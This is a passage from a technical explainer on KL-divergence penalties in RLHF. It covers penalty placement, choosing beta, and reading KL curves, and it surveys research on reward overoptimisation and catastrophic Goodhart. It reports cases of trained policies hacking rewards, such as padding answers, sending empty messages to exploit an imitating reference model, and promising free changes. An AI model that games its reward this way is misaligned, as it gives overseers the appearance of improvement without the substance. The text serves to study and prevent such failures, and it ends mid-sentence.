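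$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With beta at 2, it gives the exploit 78% of the probability instead of 1%. A team that puts the penalty in the loss to guard against exploits should therefore use the gradient of k2. Yao and colleagues describe a version in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

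### Placing the penalty in the reward or the loss

The InstructGPT team subtracted the penalty from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. The PPO algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The outcome includes the penalties on later tokens, so a token that leads to improbable text gets a lower advantage.

Much of the training for reasoning models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which omits PPO's learned estimate of the expected outcome. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. The usual implementation adds a per-token KL penalty to the loss, often estimated with k3.

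Yao and colleagues show that this placement omits part of the penalty. A token affects the probability of everything that follows it, but a penalty in the loss charges it only for its own divergence. The gradient of the full objective gives token $t$ the weight

$$A - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid y_{<j})},$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and the sum runs from the current token to the end. Suppose that the airline assistant's reference model often begins with "Of course", but rarely goes on to promise a free change. A penalty on each token separately barely discourages "Of course". The full sum also charges the opening for the improbable promise that follows it.

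Moving the penalty into the reward lets PPO account for this future divergence, but causes a different problem in GRPO. That algorithm divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, so it would divide the penalty too. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the penalties vary little. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, which doubles the penalty, and about 0.1 when 99% are correct, which multiplies it by ten. If every answer in the group earns the same reward before the penalty, only the differences in divergence remain and beta cancels out, so the penalty would act at full strength however small beta was.

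Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the original reward and subtract the future-KL sum afterwards. They tested the options on three Qwen3 models trained on about 12,000 maths problems. For the two larger models, the table gives the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. MATH500 has 500 problems and AIME25 has 30, so one AIME25 problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

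| Penalty | 4B, MATH500 | 4B, AIME25 | 30B, MATH500 | 30B, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 27.5 |
| In the loss | 91.1 | 50.9 | 90.2 | 22.0 |
| In the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| After the advantage | 92.9 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 45.2 |

The new placement is clearly better for the largest model. For the 4B model, the ordinary penalty in the loss does better on AIME25, and the results for the smallest model are also mixed. The most useful finding for practice is that every run with the penalty in the reward collapsed, although this applies to GRPO and not to PPO. But all of these runs used automatic checks of maths answers, so they can't show which placement best limits hacking of a learned reward model.

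### Choosing a value

Because only the ratio of reward to beta matters, a beta copied from another project is of little use unless the two rewards have the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference model. With that scaling and a beta of 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms).

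They also found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust beta after each update:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

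In one experiment, the target was 8 nats. At a divergence of 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so it raises beta by 2%. At 7.2 nats, the error is −0.1, and the controller lowers beta by 1%. The clip prevents one noisy measurement from changing beta sharply, but it also slows the controller, which needs about 35 consecutive updates at the maximum rate to double beta.

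The controller makes runs comparable, but it doesn't make the target safe. In the three-response example, with a target of just 1 nat, the controller would settle at a beta of about 1.22, where the policy outputs the exploit 15% of the time. If a better exploit became available during training, the controller would raise beta only once the divergence exceeded the target.

Most developers have since returned to fixed values. Lambert cites open-instruct, a public training codebase that applies a beta of 0.05 in the loss. Yao and colleagues used 0.01. Many recipes for verifiable rewards set beta to zero.

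These values are small. With beta at 0.05, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, in relative probability at the optimum, which is enough to favour almost any fluent exploit. Runs with such a small beta presumably work because they stop long before the optimum or because their rewards have few exploits. Run length and learning rate also limit drift, so a team that extends a run should check again whether its beta is adequate.

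The best beta also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared a reward model of 13 billion parameters with one of 70 billion. With the smaller model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta decreased. With the larger one, results were better at low values. A team that improves its reward model can therefore try a lower beta, and a team that switches to a weaker one needs to retune beta.

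In the same experiments, AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses, showed the opposite pattern, with the highest scores at the lowest beta tested. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that this was because the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences. A judge that shares the reward model's biases will favour too small a beta, so the people or model used to select beta should not also have supplied the training preferences.

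Setting the KL penalty also involves choosing a reference model. This is usually the instruction-tuned model, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In that case, the same beta allows movement away from a model that may already have drifted.

### The penalty and the trust region

Most RLHF algorithms also include a second restriction that people sometimes confuse with the KL penalty. PPO uses a *trust region* to limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, which prevents a noisy gradient from wrecking the model in one step. The trust region moves with the policy during the run, whereas the KL penalty is measured from a fixed reference model.

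A trust region therefore doesn't stop slow drift. If each update could raise a response's probability by at most 20%, the exploit could still climb from 0.01% to 49% in 47 updates. A reference penalty doesn't prevent a single destructive update if the policy is still close to the reference.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restrictions conflict as training goes on. The policy has to stay near both its starting point $\pi_0$ and its current version $\pi_t$, and the overlap between these regions shrinks as they move apart. They propose a single objective that replaces the ordinary penalty with a weighted pair:

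$$\beta\Big(\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. Their algorithm, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), samples responses from the current policy and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, weighting each by $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^{\alpha}\exp(A/\beta)$. This weight is higher for responses with a high advantage and lower for those that have become much more probable since the start. The weights are capped to stop a few outliers from dominating, and a cap of 20 worked best.

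He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger Qwen model supplied the rewards, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs with those of the starting model. DAR won 92.4% of comparisons on average, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were nearly tied on harmlessness. In a separate test with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR's lead was smaller, but its answers were shorter than GRPO's, so padding is unlikely to explain the lead.

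The closed form suggests a more modest interpretation than an escape from the reference model. Suppose that training repeats the exact update until the policy stops changing, so that $\pi = \pi_t$. The solution is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(y)}{\alpha\beta}\right),$$

which is the optimum of an ordinary penalty towards the starting model with a coefficient of $\alpha\beta$. The trust-region term affects the route and the speed but not the destination. At the values that He and colleagues held fixed in their tests of individual settings, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the effective coefficient is only 0.005. (The real algorithm also normalises advantages and caps weights, so this is an approximation.)

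He and colleagues compare methods across many values of beta, and report that DAR earns more reward for less divergence. But for DAR they plot the weighted pair of divergences, with most of the weight on the distance from the recent policy, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the other methods. Their test with $\alpha$ at zero is more informative. With only the trust region and no pull towards the starting model, the policy hacked the reward by writing needlessly long answers, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response.

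### Reading the KL curve

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the divergence should begin at zero. Lambert shows a healthy example from a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B, with a verifiable reward and beta set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the divergence rises and then fluctuates without growing out of control. Some rise is necessary, since a policy that never departs from the reference has learned nothing. Lambert says a very large divergence usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

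The total KL divergence means little without the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. The garbled summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment had diverged by about five nats per token. Longer responses also raise the total even if the divergence per token stays constant, so it helps to plot both the total and the per-token divergence.

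Several unhealthy patterns have likely explanations:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero before the first update | The two models score the same text under different conditions | Sampling temperature, dropout, prompt format |
| Near zero throughout, with a flat reward | Beta is too large for the reward's scale, or the learning rate is too low | The size of the penalty relative to differences in reward |
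| Negative on average | Noise in k1, or samples from an older policy | k3 on fresh samples |
| Sudden jump along with the reward | The policy has found an exploit | The highest-scoring new samples |
| Sudden jump while the reward falls | An update was too large | The trust region and learning rate |
| Steady climb after the reward has levelled off | Drift that earns nothing | An earlier checkpoint, or a larger beta |

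The average can also hide a serious failure on a few prompts. If a policy always gives the 0.0001-probability exploit on 1% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, its average divergence is only 0.09 nats, even though its divergence on the affected prompts is 9.2 nats. Sorting the samples by their log-ratio, $-d$, and reading those at the top would expose the exploit even though the curve looks flat.

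## Checking how far the penalty protects the true reward

The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but developers also need to know whether the policy's responses have improved. This requires a measure of the true reward, and researchers have used a larger reward model or an AI judge as a substitute. Mathematical results help with cases that are hard to measure, such as a response so rare that no test would include it, but which the reward model overrates so much that training might still find it.

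### A synthetic gold standard

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward, and called it the *gold* reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

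They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. This has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted it well:

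$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gold reward returns to its starting level when $d$ is twice its peak value for best-of-$n$, or $e$ times its peak value for reinforcement learning. In terms of KL divergence, that is 4 times and about 7.4 times the value at the peak. So if the gold reward in a reinforcement learning run peaks at 10 nats, it is back at its starting level by about 74 nats, although the proxy reward may be higher than ever.

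Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$. It then passed a strict test by correctly predicting results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They chose the RL curve after seeing all their data, and it can't hold near zero because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a divergence that works for one method can't be assumed to work for the other.

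Gao and colleagues varied beta using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger beta made the divergence level off earlier. At any given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping an unpenalised run early. The higher proxy reward agrees with the theory, because the best penalised policy earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence.

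Early stopping is still a form of protection. With a suitable beta, a run can settle near the peak on its own, whereas someone has to decide when to stop an unpenalised run. This experiment suggests that if a team can measure the true reward at regular checkpoints, choosing the best checkpoint would work about as well as using the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. All their runs also used PPO's trust region, which slowed the drift from the starting model.

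The gold reward is also flawed. One prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", the correct answer, and the best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes with a much lower gold score. But the best of 30,000, which described a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any gap between the gold model and human judgment. Real reward hacking could therefore begin earlier than these curves indicate.

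*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

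Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt, then

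$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Even if $p$ were 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the data-limited ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The divergence $K$ should grow no faster than the logarithm of $M$, so doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats more divergence.

In the experiment, the peak gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ and calculated the best penalised policy directly from sampled responses, without training any policies. Their best-of-$n$ tests stopped at 8,192 responses, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further. Their theory also predicts that the gold reward levels off, so it can't explain why the gold reward falls.

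### Runs with and without a penalty

If the penalty mostly stops a run early, a run that is short or restricted in some other way may not need it. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which here had about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model. A pool of language models compared the answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A separate test measured the percentage of correct facts in generated biographies.

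| Model | Win rate | Correct facts | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| LoRA with a KL penalty | 46.7–47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| LoRA without a penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |
| Full fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |

The range in the second row covers two ways of estimating the KL divergence. Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate. But the unpenalised model wrote biographies that were 27% longer and slightly less accurate, which may be mild reward hacking that a judge that favours long answers would miss.

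Win rates still depended on distance from the reference. They were highest when the divergence was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and fell above that range. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits drift by itself, because it leaves most of the network unchanged. They lacked the resources to test this by running full fine-tuning without a penalty. Their result supports leaving out the penalty in a short LoRA run if someone checks the outputs, but provides little evidence about other kinds of training.

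In the energy-loss experiments by Miao and colleagues, the penalised versions of both Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B lost least often to a common opponent. On helpfulness prompts, the opponent won 57% of comparisons against the supervised Llama2-7B model, 65% against the policy trained without a penalty and 49% against the policy trained with one. With Mistral-7B, training without a penalty reduced the opponent's wins on helpfulness from 61% to 48%, but raised them on harmlessness from 56% to 62%. Unpenalised training can help on one task and hurt on another, even with the same base model.

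The opponent's regulariser works on the network's activations instead of its output probabilities. Energy loss is the total absolute activation entering the final layer minus the total leaving it, averaged over the tokens of the response. It rose during training and was unusually high for responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking. Miao and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how far energy loss moves from the supervised model's value. With Llama3-8B, this penalty beat the KL penalty by 59% to 11% on helpfulness and by 46% to 21% on harmlessness; the remaining comparisons were ties. On summaries, even a simple length penalty did better against the opponent than the KL penalty did. A penalty aimed at a known exploit can evidently outperform one that discourages every kind of change.

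These findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same divergence. Miao and colleagues compared them at the end of training, when an unpenalised run may be well past its peak. Their results show that a penalty is better than training for too long, but not that it is better than stopping at the right time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Experiments can only reveal exploits that some policy has reached. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead uses proofs to examine whether a small KL divergence rules out severe reward hacking. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how often the reference model produces responses with extreme errors.

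A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Theorem 1 states that, if the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. One can construct such a distribution by moving a probability of $c/t$ above a high threshold $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean and about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$ to the divergence. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows.

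Suppose that the reward has a Pareto distribution, with $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$ for $x$ above 1. Its mean is 2, and the average of the values above any threshold $t$ is $2t$. Moving a probability of 0.001 above 10,000 therefore adds about $0.001 \times 20{,}000 = 20$ to the mean. The reference probability of that region is $10^{-8}$, so the divergence is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105.$$

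Raising the threshold makes the same gain cheaper still:

| Threshold | Reference probability above it | Policy's probability above it | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.00001 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

With beta at 0.5, the policy in the second row has a penalty of 0.005 and a gain of 20. If the gain comes entirely from errors unrelated to quality, the policy's true reward is no higher than the reference model's. This policy would look the same on a KL curve as one that had learned nothing.

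Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. Suppose that the reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The distribution that raises the mean by 20 with the smallest divergence is an exponential with mean 21. Its divergence is $20 - \log 21 \approx 17$ nats, about 1,600 times the divergence needed in the Pareto case.

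Theorem 3 extends the argument from distributions of reward to language models. Each step only adds a token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any desired reweighting of responses, some policy produces it. Together, the three theorems imply the failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have a KL divergence near zero and an enormous proxy reward but no improvement in true reward.

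Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. The true reward of the best penalised policy then grows without limit as beta approaches zero. (The theorem as stated omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues later list it as a requirement.) This happens because $\exp(U/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(V/\beta)$ and $\exp(X/\beta)$, so when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error's factor changes only the distribution of $X$. If both are normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of $K$ nats raises the proxy reward by $2\sqrt{K}$ and the true reward by $\sqrt{K}$. Half the apparent gain is error, but the true reward never falls, so a weaker penalty is always better.

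The theorem holds only if "light-tailed" means lighter than any exponential. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and beta is below 1, the proxy reward can grow faster than the penalty, and no best policy exists.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, and both assume that errors are independent of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to the reference model's level if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are sufficiently light-tailed. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a danger even without a KL penalty, and switching to best-of-$n$ sampling would not avoid it.

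Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample without it. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But a proxy score of 10 almost always comes from an ordinary response with a large positive error, because an error of 9 is 4.5 standard deviations out, while a true reward of 10 is 10 standard deviations out. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. It should be 1, because the responses most likely to cross a very high threshold are those at the top of the error-prone range. With either limit, harder selection eventually stops producing better responses.

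Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice: a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

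They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Suppose that a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches the chat model. Its divergence is

$$0.01\,(\log 0.01 + 1339.70) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats},$$

as the paper reports. For the reward, the paper prints $0.01\,(2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571$, but this product is 0.01905. The printed answer is correct if the chat model's average reward is −0.3329, so a minus sign has probably been lost. In either case, the exploit is a terrible bargain. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could output only the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's responses, which would raise a normally distributed reward by nearly five standard deviations.

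These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for those two models, but they can't exclude it. In the Pareto example, the policy exploits a region with a reference probability of $10^{-8}$, which 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss. A search for high-scoring sequences can find less probable ones, but it covers a tiny fraction of possible texts. The tests also measured rewards, not errors. A strictly heavy tail is impossible for a model that accepts only finitely many inputs, so the practical risk depends on whether the policy can reach enormous scores at a realistic KL divergence. Rewards such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed, are a greater concern than the output of a typical reward model.

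The theorems also show only that bad policies exist, and training still has to find one. If the exploit has a probability of $10^{-8}$ per episode, 2 million episodes would have about a 2% chance of sampling it, unless training led towards it gradually. Kwa and colleagues expect that the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty.

If rewards are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence, meaning that responses with large errors tend to be bad in other ways, perhaps because the features that inflate a reward model's score also annoy people. This is the most plausible explanation for ordinary reward hacking, and it means the reassuring Theorem 4 doesn't apply to current systems.

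### Bounded rewards

Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range rules out the Pareto exploit. It also makes it possible to calculate how much any given divergence can change the reward. The earlier formula for the penalised objective implies that no policy can exceed $\beta\log Z$. So for any positive $\beta$, with $\bar r$ as the reference model's average reward and $K$ as the KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \;\le\; \beta K + \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}\right].$$

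If the reward always lies within a range of width $B$, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma limits the last logarithm to $B^2/8\beta^2$. The right-hand side is then at most $\beta K + B^2/8\beta$. This is smallest when $\beta = B/\sqrt{8K}$, where the two terms are equal, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}.$$

Applying the same steps to $-r$ gives the same limit on how far the expected reward can fall. This limit is the Pinsker bound, which textbooks usually derive from an inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance. The derivation here follows the proof by Aouad and colleagues for normally distributed rewards, with $B/2$ in place of the standard deviation.

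The bound holds for any reward in a limited range, including the true reward, however bad the reward model is. On a scale from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can lower the true reward by at most 0.1, and a divergence of 0.5 nats by at most 0.5. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is the whole scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Useful training usually goes far beyond 2 nats. The best win rates in the LoRA experiments came at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, which amounts to between 10 and 24 nats for a 200-token response. The assumption of a bounded reward is easy to satisfy, but the small divergence that makes the guarantee useful is not. The penalty's practical success must therefore come from the kinds of errors that reward models make near the reference, which this bound ignores. (A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence supports a lower bound that does take the proxy's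 accuracy into account.)

A single terrible outcome also widens the range of the true reward. Suppose that a correct answer from the airline assistant is worth 1 and the worst possible answer is worth −999. Then a divergence of 0.0002 nats could lower the average true reward by 10. Clipping the proxy doesn't help, because it leaves the true reward unchanged and hides how much worse one mistake is than another. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge losses if its rewards were clipped. An automatic check that returns 0 or 1 is bounded by design, but it can still pass a wrong answer.

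### Low average error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data. In the earlier three-response example, the exploit's inflated score adds only 0.001 to the average error on the reference model's responses. Yet when beta is 0.5, the trained policy mostly produces the exploit and loses almost all of the true reward.

A stronger penalty fixes that example, but for any fixed beta, some rarer exploit defeats it. Suppose every ordinary response deserves a score of 1 and receives it, while a worthless response with reference probability $10^{-8}$ receives 2.84. With beta at 0.1, the exponential multiplies the exploit's relative weight by $e^{18.4}$, or nearly $10^8$, so the best penalised policy gives the exploit about half the time. Its divergence is about 8.5 nats, which is not unusual. The reward model's average error is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, and a test set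 of a million responses would have a 1% chance of containing the exploit.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) measures harm by *regret*, the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable. It proves that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training is regularised.

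The crucial condition is that the data give very little probability to some overrated response. Free-form text easily meets this condition because almost every possible response is rare. If the reference gave every response a probability of at least 0.01, an average error of 0.001 would mean that no single error could exceed 0.1. The best policy under the proxy would then fall short of the best achievable by at most 0.2. For free text, the smallest probabilities are so low that no realistic test error gives such a guarantee. The examples and proofs don't establish how often real reward models have such exploits or how often training finds them.

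### When the reference model is itself an imitation

A small divergence from the reference model is reassuring only if that model behaves well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose airline staff never promise a free change, but a model trained on their messages does so with probability 0.001. The staff's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because the policy sometimes makes a promise they never make.

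Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the human data, and gives each one a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of length. One such program behaves like a person until some new kind of event happens, then maximises the agent's reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as the program for ordinary human behaviour, so no amount of data from before the event can lower its weight relative to that program. If it takes $\Delta$ more bits to write, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the ordinary program.

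A policy can therefore start maximising reward after the event with a KL penalty of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed allows a looser 1.44 nats per bit.) For a strategy that takes 20 extra bits, the penalty is at most 14 nats, however long the policy continues with it. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

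No current system meets these assumptions. The ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed. The theorem also assumes an agent that can work out how to get near-maximal reward, and its result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that language models meet the assumptions exactly. They tested a weaker claim, that a KL-regularised policy can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue simple patterns.

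In their experiment, the policy plays a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, writes the student's messages and also serves as the reference model. Another small model scores the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score is the teacher's reward. An episode lasts 256 tokens. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed limit on total divergence over an episode, and trained policies with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

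With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the KL budget. Once they had set the pattern of the conversation, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further empty messages added almost no KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat policy in 84.7%.

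With a divergence of 10 nats, a policy can almost always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the policy had moved further from human behaviour than from the reference model's imitation of it. They didn't measure how often real teachers do this, but their guess is reasonable, since pretrained models are known to fall into repetition. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit, and a developer who read the transcripts would have noticed the problem at once.

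When a policy acts over many steps, a low divergence per token can hide a complete change of behaviour near the start, so the total divergence is a more useful guide for setting a penalty. Over 256 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.04 nats per token, which is below the range with the best win rates in the LoRA experiments. Longer conversations would lower this average further without making the teacher any less silent. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes and kept the total budget fixed, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

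Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL. A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because it would let a policy put probability on actions that even a perfect reference never takes. Their proposed reference keeps several plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, this reference never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do, so limiting a policy's KL divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the humans. The lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

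## Choosing a different regulariser or a more cautious reward

Developers who find an ordinary KL penalty inadequate can keep the same reference model but measure the policy's distance from it differently, steer training away from policies that the reward model tends to misjudge, or make the reward model more cautious. Researchers have tested most of these alternatives only on small models or in simulations, so how each one works matters as much as its test results.

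### A penalty tied to the proxy's accuracy

The Pinsker bound limits how much harm a small divergence can do, but it doesn't depend on how good the proxy is. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan derive a bound that does. They define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that makes a policy worse than the reference. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward only over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, but allows a proxy to be very wrong about behaviour that the reference rarely shows.

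Their bound compares policies by their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards, $\text{sd}$ a reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, and $\Delta J$ the change in average reward relative to that policy. Then

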